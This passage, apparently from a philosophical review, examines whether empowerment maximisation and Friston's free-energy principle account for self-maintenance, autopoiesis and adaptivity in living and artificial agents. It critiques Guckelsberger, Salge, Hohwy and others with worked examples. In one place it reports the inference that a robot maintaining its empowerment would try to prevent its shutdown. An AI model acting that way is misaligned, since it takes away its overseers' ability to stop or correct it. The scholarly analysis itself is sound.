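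3. An agent with zero empowerment cannot meet its needs, so its organisation will decay, and it cannot recover without outside help. Zero empowerment therefore marks the viability boundary.
4. Keeping empowerment above zero means keeping the agent's internal organisation coherent, and this organisation is what makes empowerment possible. Maintaining empowerment thus preserves the capacity to maintain empowerment.
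5. This circle is a second-order homeostasis, because what the system holds steady is its own organisation, as in Maturana and Varela's account of autopoiesis.
6. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero therefore has organisational closure.

In the third step, Guckelsberger and Salge redefine death as the point after which an agent can no longer recover by itself, even if its parts are intact. They use "information-theoretic death" for the later stage, when the agent's organisation is completely lost and no outside help can restore it. A robot without power is dead only in the first sense, because someone could restart it. Guckelsberger and Salge infer that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to prevent a shutdown.

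### Whether zero empowerment means death

Death reduces empowerment to zero. Guckelsberger and Salge hold that zero empowerment also implies death, but their example doesn't show this. They point out that a robot can be off with a full battery, which makes energy a poor indicator of death, whereas a robot that is off always has zero empowerment. But a running robot can also have zero empowerment, for example if its sensor is broken.

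Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make a weaker claim in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, although one of them, Polani, co-invented empowerment. They treat a terminal state, their term for an absorbing state such as death, as sufficient for zero empowerment, and they link higher empowerment to better chances of survival only "in expectation".

Living bodies are harder cases than robots. A surgical patient under a general anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant can neither move nor feel anything, yet the heart beats and the cells go on replacing their proteins. Guckelsberger and Salge can answer that the patient would soon suffocate without a ventilator and so cannot recover without help. That answer doesn't cover a person who faints and regains consciousness unaided a minute later.

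A longer horizon solves the problem of fainting. Over the next ten seconds, nothing the unconscious person could attempt would change what they sense, so their empowerment is zero. Over ten minutes it is positive, because that horizon includes actions they could take after waking.

The horizon also distinguishes death from crossing the viability boundary, which Guckelsberger and Salge conflate. A diver trapped under ice has plenty of empowerment over the next few seconds, because she can still swim in any direction. Over the next ten minutes her empowerment is zero, because every sequence of strokes ends in drowning. Zero empowerment at a long horizon can therefore indicate that an agent has crossed the viability boundary, while a dead agent has zero empowerment at every horizon. Christov-Moore and colleagues make this distinction in words, saying that an agent loses its "integrity" once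 a terminal state has become inevitable, which may be well before the agent reaches that state.

The horizon must also be shorter than the agent's remaining lifespan, or a healthy agent will score zero too, as some did in the scarcity experiment.

An organism's empowerment depends on which of its processes the modeller counts as actions. Staphylococcus bacteria have no flagella and cannot swim, so they live on whatever nutrients reach them. If the modeller counts only movement, a thriving staphylococcus has zero empowerment all its life. If the modeller also counts pumping ions and secreting enzymes, its empowerment is positive. Zero empowerment therefore marks death only if the modeller has already worked out which processes keep the organism alive and counted them as actions.

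### Measuring viability without measuring control

It is possible to define the viability boundary directly, with no reference to what an agent can control. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, does this using the viability kernel, a standard construction from control theory. The kernel K is the largest set of states that satisfies

$$K = \{\, s \text{ safe} : \text{some affordable action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq K \,\}$$

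where Post(s,a) is the set of all states that might follow if the agent takes action a in state s. An action is affordable if its cost does not exceed the agent's current budget. To find the kernel, a program starts with every safe state and repeatedly removes those from which each affordable action might lead outside the set. For the diver, a state is safe if there is air in the tank. When the diver has one breath left and no hole within reach, every action leads to a state without air, so the program removes that state on its first pass. On its second pass it removes the state with two breaths left, because every action from there leads to a state it has already removed.

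Tsiokos computed the viability kernel and empowerment separately for agents in a small ring-shaped world and treated them as complementary measures. An agent with only one available action has zero empowerment at every horizon, because it has nothing to choose between. But if that action always keeps it in safe states, all of those states belong to the kernel, and the agent can survive indefinitely. An agent can therefore be viable without having control, even if the two often go together in animals that have to look for food.

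*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) considers another direct measure, the probability that a system is in its viability set, which contains the states in which it can continue to maintain itself. The paper's preferred measure is negative entropy, which is high when the system is likely to be in one of only a few states. If a system could be in almost any state and only a few are viable, it is probably not in a viable one. Low entropy is therefore necessary for staying viable, but it is not sufficient, since a frozen corpse also has low entropy.

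Measures based on a viability set are hard to apply because someone has to specify which states are viable. For a bacterium, that would mean listing the combinations of thousands of chemical concentrations that it can survive. Empowerment needs only a model of how actions affect sensor readings. This is a good reason to use it as a proxy for viability, which is what *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2017) calls it. But the later steps of the 2016 argument need more than a proxy, because they equate maintaining empowerment with maintaining the organisation.

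### Whether keeping options open is self-production

The circular condition in step 4 is easy to satisfy. A gambler who runs out of money cannot place another bet, so keeping some money preserves the gambler's ability to keep some money. This does not mean that the gambler's bank balance produces itself. The same circularity holds, in any kind of system, for any quantity that cannot recover once it reaches zero.

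An agent can be empowered and avoid death without producing its own body, as a character in a computer game shows. Suppose the character can run, jump, climb and open doors, and dies permanently if it falls into a pit. It may have several bits of empowerment, and a program that maximises its empowerment may keep it away from the pits. But nothing the character does produces its limbs, sensors or the boundary between it and the rest of the game. The computer redraws it in every frame whether it moves or not.

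Bich and Arnellos identify the source of this problem when they criticise attempts to interpret autopoiesis through Ashby's work. In Ashby's framework, the system's parts and possible states are fixed, and organisation is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next. An autopoietic system makes and breaks down its own parts, so its possible states keep changing. Bich and Arnellos credit the embryologist Paul Weiss with a related distinction between a system's operation and its maintenance. A muscle operates when it contracts, and the body maintains it by building new muscle protein.

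Empowerment belongs on Ashby's side of this divide. Its formula takes as given the possible actions, the possible sensor readings and the probabilities that connect them. A living fish and a factory-built robot fish that matches its movements and senses would have the same empowerment if those probabilities were the same, so we couldn't use empowerment to tell which of them repairs itself. Bich and Arnellos argue more generally that systems with quite different internal mechanisms can behave the same way, which is why reproducing a living thing's behaviour doesn't reproduce its organisation.

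Tsiokos also treats holding together and having control as separate matters. One score in the experiments measured how far the system failed to keep a stable identity when an observer ignored its small-scale details. Adding a repair mechanism lowered this score from 1, the worst possible value, to 0. A different change, which let the agent improve its skill, raised its median empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

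Guckelsberger and Salge could reply that their argument covers only precarious agents, which do decay if they lose control of the world. Staying empowered may well be necessary for those agents to survive. But then the agent's own chemistry or machinery produces the closure, and the agent uses empowerment as a guide to protecting it. The claim in step 6 that keeping empowerment above zero "realises organisational closure" reverses this relationship.

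### Adaptivity and the windy bridge

The case for adaptivity is stronger, because adaptivity is about what a system does, not how it came to have its parts. Di Paolo's first clause requires an agent to tell safer tendencies from more dangerous ones. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an empowered agent does this by comparing the empowerment of the states it could reach. The second clause requires effective action, and they argue that the agent satisfies it by choosing the action that leads to the most empowerment. As evidence, they cite the scarcity experiment, in which empowered agents rationed food.

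Di Paolo assumed a system robust enough to survive some damage and so have time to respond, but many artificial agents either function perfectly or fail completely. Guckelsberger and Salge answer this difficulty with the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind. The agent is unharmed until it falls, but it is more likely to fall from the edge than from the middle, so it can still tell better positions from worse ones.

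Suppose the bridge is three planks wide and, one time in ten, a gust pushes the agent one plank to the right. For simplicity, let the agent's empowerment be 2 bits on any plank and 0 in the river. Stepping onto the right-hand plank then has an expected empowerment of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 bits. Stepping onto the middle plank has an expected empowerment of 2 bits, because a gust would only move the agent to the right-hand plank. The agent therefore chooses the middle plank, even without an explicit penalty for falling.

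Guckelsberger and Salge conclude from the example that adaptivity is useful but not strictly necessary for sense-making. The example doesn't support this. The agent on the bridge lacks robustness, but it distinguishes tendencies and acts on them, which is what adaptivity means.

The agent's avoidance of danger also depends largely on noise, such as wind. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, note that an empowered agent might prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff. It would not jump, but the option adds to its possible outcomes. Noise in its movements makes it prefer to stand slightly back from the edge, because it can no longer be sure of not falling.

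This preference can lead an agent to rank the edge of a fatal drop above a harmless wall. Suppose an agent on a tiled floor, with no wind, can move one tile in any of four directions or stay where it is, and has a horizon of 2 steps. In the open it can end up on 13 different tiles. Beside a long wall it can reach only 9. At the edge of an equally long drop it can reach the same 9 tiles or die, which makes 10 possible outcomes.

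An agent that maximizes empowerment may also avoid something harmless. Salge and Polani describe experiments with a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion would not follow the player into a harmless, narrow corridor because there were fewer places to go inside. In another version, the player could shoot arrows, and the companion avoided standing in the line of fire. This apparently proper response to a threat depended on the companion's model of the player, in which every action was equally likely. When the researchers changed the model to one in which the player would never kill the companion, the companion was less inclined to flee.

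Empowerment can also draw an agent to things that have nothing to do with survival. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that becomes stuck on a switch with many settings. If the agent can directly select any of 64 settings, the switch provides 6 bits of empowerment in a single step, more than most places where the agent could find food. Guckelsberger and Salge expect an agent that improves its empowerment locally to improve it in the wider world, and they cite simulations in which an agent's local surroundings reflected the structure of the whole. This expectation fails for the switch, because a hungry agent with a short horizon would stay beside it until starvation was only a few steps away.

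Guckelsberger and Salge also claim that empowered agents exceed Di Paolo's definition, because they improve their position all the time and not only "in some circumstances". Two earlier examples count against this claim. Some simulated agents became indifferent once every path led to death, and in the choice between two doors, an agent that maximised expected empowerment accepted a one-in-ten risk of death. An agent whose only goal was to keep its empowerment above zero would have taken the safe door, so maintaining empowerment is not simply a special case of maximising it, contrary to Guckelsberger and Salge's view. Salge and Polani later wrote more carefully that maximising empowerment acts "to some extent" as a surrogate for a drive towards self-preservation.

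### Whose value it is

Guckelsberger and colleagues propose a test for whether a goal belongs to a system or to its designer. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool, Colton's program that paints portraits in a style determined partly by a simulated mood. Asked why it chose a style, the program could truthfully cite the newspaper article that set its mood. Asked why it read the newspaper, it could only answer that its programmer had told it to. Further questions lead back to the programmer's wish for the program to appear creative. Guckelsberger and colleagues argue that the questioning ends satisfactorily only when the goal serves the system's own continued existence. By this test they reject a group of robots that sought out moderately unfamiliar tunes, since it is unclear what hearing such tunes has to do with a robot's viability.

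A robot that maximises empowerment avoids the edge of a bridge because it would have fewer options there. Why it should preserve its options depends on the kind of robot. If losing them would lead to its decay, the explanation can end with its own survival. If it is an ordinary robot that could sit safely in a cupboard, the explanation is that a programmer designed it to maximise empowerment.

Guckelsberger and Salge call empowerment "sufficiently intrinsic". An agent can calculate it from its own sensors and actuators without assigning any sensor a meaning in advance. This is an improvement on a robot with inputs labelled hunger and thirst, because nobody has to decide which readings are good. Someone must still choose which readings and actions to include, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Tsiokos tested a system that followed an external timetable it could not alter. The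 system's calculated empowerment was 1 bit under a model that wrongly treated the timetable as the system's own choice, and zero under the correct model.

One response is to let the agent's sensors and actuators develop instead of setting them in advance. Guckelsberger and Salge point to work by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who artificially evolved sensors and actuators, using empowerment as the fitness measure and limiting how much information the agent could process. This removes one of the designer's decisions, but the designer still chooses the fitness measure and the limit. Evolving better sensors also doesn't make the agent's existence depend on its empowerment.

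### What Guckelsberger and Salge concede

Guckelsberger and Salge accept that maximising empowerment does not make an agent precarious. The precariousness has to come from the designer or from the way the agent depends on its environment. They also accept that they have not shown how an agent could make itself a distinct unit, as Maturana and Varela's definition requires. Their argument assumes that a boundary between agent and world already exists. They say it is unclear whether an agent that formed its own boundary would maintain it by maximising empowerment. Following Froese and Ziemke, they note that nobody has a test for such a boundary outside biochemistry.

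They have two suggestions for narrowing this gap. In one, empowerment is a "meta-variable" that summarises more specific drives. A robot can run out of energy, but its motors might also seize or its cameras fail, and any of these faults would lower its empowerment. An agent could therefore maintain empowerment by regulating energy, temperature and wear separately, and empowerment might also shape new drives of this kind. The suggestion is plausible for faults that soon affect what the agent can do or sense, but it works poorly for slow damage. A tumour may grow for years before it changes what a person can do in the next hour, so an agent that looked only an hour ahead would have no reason to treat it.

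The other suggestion is to design an environment instead of an agent, in the hope that a self-constituting agent will emerge there, as Froese and Ziemke wanted. Guckelsberger and Salge propose that empowerment could guide the choice of environment. Designers would look for conditions that favour processes which behave as if they were maximising empowerment, without specifying which drives should develop. This is still a research proposal. The processes that formed such an agent would explain its self-production, and empowerment would describe how those processes behave. A year later, Guckelsberger and colleagues still listed building a physical agent that can counteract its own precariousness as a future engineering challenge.

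### Empowerment on the five questions

1. What does the system maintain? An empowered agent maintains its influence over its own sensor readings. This is neither a set of essential variables nor an organisation, although in an animal that has to forage it usually depends on both.

2. Does the quantity register distance from the viability boundary? Only roughly. With a suitable horizon, empowerment often falls before an agent reaches the point of no return. But it also falls in safe corridors, and it can be higher beside a deadly drop than beside a wall.

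3. Does a system that follows the objective move away from the boundary? In many simulated worlds it does, which is enough for Di Paolo's "in some circumstances". It can fail when death is certain within the horizon, when the danger lies beyond the horizon, or when a risky action promises enough extra options.

4. Does the account explain how the system produces itself? No. The formula takes the agent's body, sensors and actuators as given, and a system that produces none of its own parts can score as highly as one that produces them all.

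5. Does the value belong to the system or to its designer? It belongs to the system only if the system would fall apart without its influence over the world. Empowerment can help such a system survive, but it cannot turn a robot that is safe in a cupboard into one that has something to lose.

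## How the free-energy principle describes a system that persists

Empowerment gives an agent something to maximise, and simulations can then test whether the agent survives. The free-energy principle takes survival as its starting point. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist, whereas the free-energy principle describes what a thing must do if it exists. The paper's mathematical derivation starts with a system that persists and ends by describing it as minimising variational free energy, a statistical quantity distinct from thermodynamic free energy.

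### States that a lasting system keeps returning to

Hohwy (2020), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, introduces the idea with a system that could in principle be in any of a vast number of states but is nearly always in states 17 to 21. The probability of finding it in state 87 is therefore low. For Hohwy, to exist as a self-organising system is to keep returning to the same few states. A system that dies or decays disperses into states it did not previously visit.

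Friston and colleagues describe the system and its surroundings together with one equation:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega$$

Here x stands for all the states, f(x) is the flow (how fast and in what direction they tend to change), and ω is random fluctuation. The fluctuations scatter the states, and the flow can bring them back together. If the two balance, the probability of finding the system in each state stops changing. These constant probabilities make up the steady-state density, p(x).

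The surprisal of a state x is −ln p(x), which measures how improbable the state is, not a feeling of surprise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats.

In a steady state, the flow can be written in terms of the density. Leaving out a correction term that is often zero,

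$$f(x) = \Gamma\,\nabla \ln p(x) + Q\,\nabla \ln p(x)$$

where Γ is the strength of the fluctuations. The first term carries the system towards more probable states, which are those with lower surprisal. The second term moves it round among equally probable states and leaves the density unchanged.

For example, suppose a person's temperature has a bell-shaped steady-state density centred on 37 degrees Celsius, with a standard deviation of half a degree. Compared with its value at 37 degrees, the surprisal is 2 nats higher at 38 degrees and 8 nats higher at 39. With only one variable there is no circulation, so the formula gives a flow back towards 37 degrees that is proportional to the deviation.

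The formula restates this regulation without explaining it. Body temperature has that density only because the body tends to return to 37 degrees. The same mathematics applies to a marble in a bowl on a shaking table. The marble is usually near the bottom, so its movements also tend to reduce surprisal.

Death is an absorbing state, meaning that an animal never leaves it, so over unlimited time the only steady state of a mortal animal is being dead. The density therefore has to describe a limited period, such as adult life. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston assumes that systems are ergodic, meaning that the share of time a system spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there, but he concedes that real organisms are ergodic only for a time. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents a later version of the principle that applies to whole paths through the states and does not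 assume a steady state.

### A statistical boundary

The density covers the system and its surroundings together, so the next step is to separate them. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, a set of states that, once known, makes the inside statistically independent of the outside. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket,

$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

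A clerk in a windowless office turns on a heater whenever a dial shows that the outdoor temperature is below 10 degrees. Anyone who sees the heater running can infer that it is probably cold outside. But someone who has already read the dial learns nothing more about the weather from the heater, so the dial acts as a blanket between the heater and the weather.

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences directly, and active states, which it does not influence directly. In a cell, the sensory states might be those of the outer membrane, and the active states those of the protein filaments beneath it. The outside affects the inside through the sensory states, and the inside affects the outside through the active states, which forms the same perception-action loop as before. Empowerment takes the boundary between agent and world as given, whereas Friston tries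 to derive it from which states affect which.

If parts of a system affect only their near neighbours, the parts between two distant ones separate them. Friston therefore considers blankets almost inevitable wherever forces act over short distances. A candle flame is an exception because gas flowing from its surface destroys any pattern almost at once. Tests are needed to show whether a visible boundary is also a statistical one. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated chemical spots that grow and divide. The simulations showed that the spots' thin boundaries did not make inside and outside independent, although a thick band of the surrounding field did.

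### Internal states as beliefs

The inside and the outside can remain correlated through the blanket. The range of likely outdoor temperatures when the clerk's heater is on differs from the range when it is off. Friston and colleagues use such correlations to treat internal states as beliefs about external ones. For each sensory state, they pair the most likely internal state with the probabilities of the external states. "Belief" here means only this pairing, and in this sense the heater has a belief about the weather.

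De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, recommends the approach to engineers but acknowledges that reading a system's internal states as beliefs is an interpretation the dynamics do not require. The equations of motion determine everything the system will do, with or without that interpretation.

### One cold reading

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation. If o is the observation, s the hidden state of the world and q(s) the belief about it,

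$$F = -\ln p(o) + \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s\mid o)}$$

The first term is the surprisal of the observation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the exact posterior, which is the probability distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the observation. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the belief equals the posterior, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal.

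Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.8 that its current spot is safe and 0.2 that it is hazardous. A cold reading has a probability of 0.1 in a safe spot and 0.9 in a hazardous one. The overall probability of a cold reading is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so its surprisal is 1.35 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hazard after a cold reading is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69.

If the animal instead considers the two possibilities equally likely, its belief is slightly wrong. The divergence is 0.08 nats, and the free energy is 1.43. Better inference can reduce the divergence to zero and the free energy to 1.35. Changing its belief cannot lower the free energy further, because a cold reading was improbable under the animal's model.

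To go lower, the animal has to change what it senses. Suppose it moves to a new spot where the same prior probabilities apply, and gets a "warm" reading. The probability of "warm" is 0.74, so the surprisal is only 0.30 nats.

| Reading | Believed probability of hazard | Surprisal | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.20 (belief not updated) | 1.35 | 0.52 | 1.86 |
| Cold | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
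| Cold | 0.69 (exact) | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Warm | 0.69 (carried over from the old spot) | 0.30 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Warm | 0.03 (exact) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) states that perception can only reduce the divergence and action can only change the surprisal. The fourth row shows that action can change the divergence too. By moving, the animal has made its old belief badly wrong, so its free energy rises until it updates that belief.

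With two hidden states, anyone can work out the surprisal by hand. De Vries gives the example of a model with 80 parameters that can each take 10 values, for which the calculation would be a sum of 10⁸⁰ terms. Free energy is useful in such cases because it has an equivalent form:

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big]$$

This version contains neither the surprisal nor the exact posterior. If q has a simple form, a program can estimate F and improve q step by step.

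Hohwy gives a different reason why a system has to use free energy. To know how surprising a sensation was, the system would need to know which states are typical of it, which would require observing countless copies of itself in every possible condition. This argument is less convincing, because the formula for free energy avoids the long sum but still contains the model, in p(o,s). Kirchhoff and colleagues respond that an organism is itself a model, so it does not have to look one up. A fish's physiology, for example, reflects how water flows.

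In their derivation, Friston and colleagues define the belief as the exact posterior, so free energy equals surprisal from the outset. The two differ only when beliefs are approximate, as they usually are in artificial agents.

The formula also has no term for harm. In the example, a cold reading has high surprisal because the animal's model gives hazards a low probability. If the prior probabilities were reversed, with 0.8 for a hazard, a cold reading would have a surprisal of 0.30 and a warm one 1.35. An animal with that model would lower its surprisal by seeking out the cold. Friston's account rules out such an animal only by assuming that hazards kill, because a system that kept entering lethal places would not survive long enough for them to be among its typical states.

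### From persistence to free energy

Friston says the usual argument before 2013 was that a system must minimise free energy to exist, because otherwise its sensory states would disperse without limit. Living things must therefore minimise it. Friston found this argument "somewhat tautological" and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists and has a Markov blanket will appear to minimise free energy.

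If a system persists, it can therefore be described in terms of free energy. This inference neither requires nor shows that the system has a drive to persist. The marble in the bowl fits the mathematics of descending surprisal, but gravity and the shape of the bowl keep it near the bottom. Similarly, a biologist still has to study a mouse's metabolism, reflexes and fears to find out what keeps it alive.

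Friston and colleagues compare the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. A thrown ball follows a path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, meaning that slight changes to the path barely change the action. The ball does not calculate this quantity or aim at anything. They add that, as a mathematical statement, the free-energy principle cannot be falsified, and that it is probably not useful by itself, just as no one can learn to throw a ball from the principle of least action. The free-energy principle leads to testable claims when someone proposes a specific model of a particular organism.

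Papers on the principle often contain phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that these phrases refer to a mathematical equivalence that allows more than one interpretation. An astronomer can describe the moon's orbit exactly by treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, even though a pilot landing there would need to know about the craters. Friston argues that, at a suitable scale, describing a brain's activity as inference can be just as exact. However, an exact description need not identify a cause, and the equivalence also allows us to describe the brain's activity without calling it inference.

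An engineer can also program an agent to calculate free energy and act to reduce it, a method called active inference. Free energy is then a real objective that affects what the agent does. Whether pursuing this objective keeps the agent in existence depends on the model and the preferences about future observations that the engineer supplies.

### Existing as gathering evidence

Hohwy calls the behaviour of a persisting system self-evidencing, a term he applied to the brain in his 2016 paper *The Self-Evidencing Brain*. He borrowed it from the philosophy of science, where it refers to a kind of circular explanation. For example, overnight rain explains why the pavement is wet, and the wet pavement is the evidence that it rained.

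In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability the model gives to the observations, so lower surprisal means more evidence. In the example, the animal's move to a warm spot raised the evidence for its model from 0.26 to 0.74. Hohwy holds that the states a system typically occupies define its model. By returning to those states, the system produces evidence for the model and so, in this sense, for its own existence. In his 2026 book *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy explains that "self" refers primarily to this circle between a model and its evidence. The word does not imply the system is aware of itself.

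The book distinguishes two ways of arguing for such ideas. On the "low road", researchers study perception, attention and action one at a time and ask whether the brain works by prediction in each case. Prediction is then an empirical hypothesis about what certain organisms may have evolved to do. Hohwy takes the "high road", which starts by analysing what it means for a self-organising system to exist and proceeds by mathematics. Hohwy therefore writes in *Conscious self-evidencing* that self-evidencing is not an evolved function of some creatures. The book adds that it would make no sense to say that only some organisms had evolved it.

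This makes self-evidencing different from a survival instinct. Mice flee from predators, while some birds on remote islands evolved without predators and let a hunter walk up to them. On Hohwy's analysis, both animals are self-evidencing for as long as they exist. The concept therefore can't explain why the mice flee and the birds don't, though natural selection can.

Hohwy believes that the analysis also offers a standard by which a system can be wrong. Suppose an animal responds to a sheep the way it has always responded to dogs. This looks like a mistake, but if the animal's dispositions are all we have to go on, we could equally say that it has the concept "dog or sheep" and is applying it correctly. Similarly, a rise in someone's heart rate could be a departure from what the body expects or part of a more complicated expectation. To solve this problem, Hohwy grounds the standard in the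 conditions for the system's existence, so that it does not depend on a teacher or programmer.

If this works, it answers Froese and Ziemke's complaint that a robot's values belong to its designer. However, it depends on typical states being good for the system, and some are not. A person may have high blood pressure constantly for twenty years. It is then a typical state for that person, with low surprisal, even though it is slowly damaging the arteries. Hohwy could appeal to the states typical of healthy humans, but then the standard would no longer come from the individual's own history.

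### A simulated primordial soup

Friston tested these ideas in *Life as we know it* with a computer simulation of a "primordial soup" of 128 moving particles, or subsystems. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that changed according to the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaos. Nearby subsystems influenced each other's electrochemical states. They also repelled one another strongly, with a weaker attraction between those whose electrochemical states matched. Another force pulled all the subsystems towards the centre. Friston randomly chose a third of the subsystems and prevented them from influencing the electrochemical states of others.

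The soup behaved like a gas with some settings and became almost crystalline with others. With most settings it formed a cluster that kept moving, usually after about 1,000 simulated seconds. The subsystems that could not influence others ended up at the cluster's edge.

To find a Markov blanket, Friston recorded which pairs of subsystems had come close enough to interact during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run. He then linked each subsystem to those it affected, those that affected it, and any others that affected the same subsystems. A standard calculation from spectral graph theory scored how strongly each subsystem belonged to the most densely connected group. Friston classified the eight with the highest scores as internal and those linked to them as the blanket. Another 82 were external, which leaves 38 for the blanket. On a plot of the cluster, the blanket surrounded the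 internal subsystems, and its active subsystems supported its sensory ones. Friston compared this arrangement to a cell membrane and its skeleton.

The layout is suggestive, but the method would find a blanket around any group in a network, as long as some of the network's other members are not linked to that group. Friston also chose the number eight. He acknowledges that a system may have many blankets and suggests that those of living things might have the lowest entropy, though he notes that a petrified stone has low entropy too.

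Friston next tested whether the internal subsystems carried information about the external ones. He summarised the internal subsystems' electrochemical activity over 512 seconds and used it to predict the movements of each external subsystem. He then repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which removes any real connection. Five of the 82 external subsystems were more predictable than the most predictable one in the reversed data. The best-predicted subsystem was furthest from the internal subsystems.

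Friston gives the probability of this result arising by chance as 0.00052, but that is the probability of more than five such cases. The probability of five or more is about 0.003, which is still low. Both figures treat the external subsystems as independent, although they interact. More importantly, a correlation between inside and outside is expected in any collection of interacting parts. Reading the internal states as beliefs requires this correlation, but it does not show that the cluster makes inferences in any stronger sense.

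In the last experiment, Friston imitated brain lesions by stopping the active, sensory or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. He left the physical forces in place and ran the simulation for another 512 seconds. Without lesions, the arrangement held. When he disabled the active subsystems, they were quickly pushed out, and the sensory ones moved in and disrupted the interior. When he disabled the sensory subsystems, they drifted away, and when he disabled the internal ones, they escaped through the blanket.

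Friston concluded that the soup showed a simple form of autopoiesis, because its structure depended on its own activity. The lesions establish that dependence, which resembles precariousness. But no subsystem ever produced another, and the production of components is central to Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis. Friston also qualifies his claims about life. In a passage on evolution, he writes that any system with an attractor, a set of states it tends to settle into, will appear to maintain homeostasis, but that this homeostasis is "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

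*On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) describes a later simulation in which cells started with a model, a set of beliefs about how they and other cells influence each other. By reducing free energy, the cells arranged themselves into a larger structure with a blanket of its own. The cells need the right model to do this, and the researchers do not claim that every set of interacting parts would do the same. They compare the model to beliefs that evolution has supplied.

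### Pendulums and organisms

If every system with a Markov blanket can be described as making inferences, the description covers many things that are not alive. Kirchhoff and colleagues illustrate this problem with two pendulum clocks that hang from the same movable beam. Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century that such clocks fall into step. The beam is the blanket between them, because once its motion is known, neither pendulum provides further information about the other. The position of one pendulum can be inferred from the position of the other, so the free-energy principle describes each as inferring the other's state. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and deny that it makes the clocks autonomous.

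"The Markov blankets of life" argues that an autonomous system must be capable of "adaptive active inference". Such a system has a model that extends into the future and includes the consequences of its own actions. It scores possible courses of action by their expected free energy and takes the one with the lowest score. A pendulum hanging from a moving beam, by contrast, responds only to the beam's current motion.

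One example is an animal that cannot swim, standing near a riverbank. It cannot safely learn by experience what happens if it goes over the edge, so it has to anticipate the result of each movement and keep its distance. This matches Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity, and it lets the animal turn away from the danger before its condition begins to worsen.

The distinction separates pendulums from animals that plan, but bacteria are harder to place. A swimming bacterium compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and changes direction more often if it has fallen. The bacterium is adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, but its mechanism doesn't obviously compare possible futures. Kirchhoff and colleagues could say that its chemistry contains an implicit model of what would happen if it swam on or turned. If an implicit model is enough, however, they need another way to show that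 a pendulum lacks one.

They also claim that any system with a Markov blanket involves autopoietic self-generation. Their own example contradicts this, because the pendulums have a blanket but produce none of their parts. Adaptive active inference adds anticipation to the account, but not self-production.

The riverbank example also shows where an animal's caution might come from. An animal with no expectations about water might enter the river to resolve its uncertainty about what happens there. Kirchhoff and colleagues suppose that this animal drowns and that natural selection then favours others that expect not to find themselves in water. Their descendants lower their expected free energy by keeping away from the bank, but they have this expectation only because animals without it tended to drown.

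## Whether persisting in the free-energy sense is self-maintenance

The free-energy principle applies to anything that lasts, so it describes a marble in a bowl as readily as a mouse. Its supporters consider this breadth a strength. Critics answer that any description fitting both must omit whatever makes the mouse's survival its own doing. Some also doubt that the mathematics covers as many systems as Friston says.

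### A control centre and a cell

Nave's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. Nave developed the thesis's argument in a 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*. The centre monitors millions of sensors and keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts. If demand rises, it calls on reserves such as a Welsh hydroelectric power station, and it uses forecasts of demand and weather to act before a shortage occurs. In free-energy terms, the centre has a narrow range of typical states, predicts departures from that range and acts to prevent them.

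The centre even depends on its own success, because its computers run on electricity from the grid. In a long blackout the backup generators would run out of fuel and the centre would stop working, but it could resume once the power returned because its copper wires and silicon chips would survive. Its activity depends on its own earlier activity, as rain depends on evaporation in the water cycle. A starved bacterium could not resume, because the existence of its parts also depends on its activity.

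Surprisal doesn't distinguish a system that rebuilds its own parts from one that a maintenance crew repairs. A modeller calculates it only from how often the system is in each state, and those frequencies could be the same in both cases.

Nave traces the omission to Ashby, who treated survival as stability under disturbance and thought an organism differed from a pendulum only in complexity. The term "free energy" can also be misleading, because in thermodynamics it means energy available to do work. A cell needs a constant supply of that energy to rebuild itself, so a cell that minimised it would have none left for repairs.

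### Closure among constraints

Nave finds a similar gap in the usual enactive definition of autonomy, which combines organisational closure with precariousness. The counterexample is a robot that plays swingball, a game in which players hit a ball tethered to a pole. The ball soon hangs still if the robot stops hitting it, and the robot's arm stops moving if the ball stops swinging past. Because each process depends on the other, the pair meets the definition. The pair would even begin to look adaptive if the robot adjusted its stroke for the wind, yet both robot and ball stay intact when the game ends.

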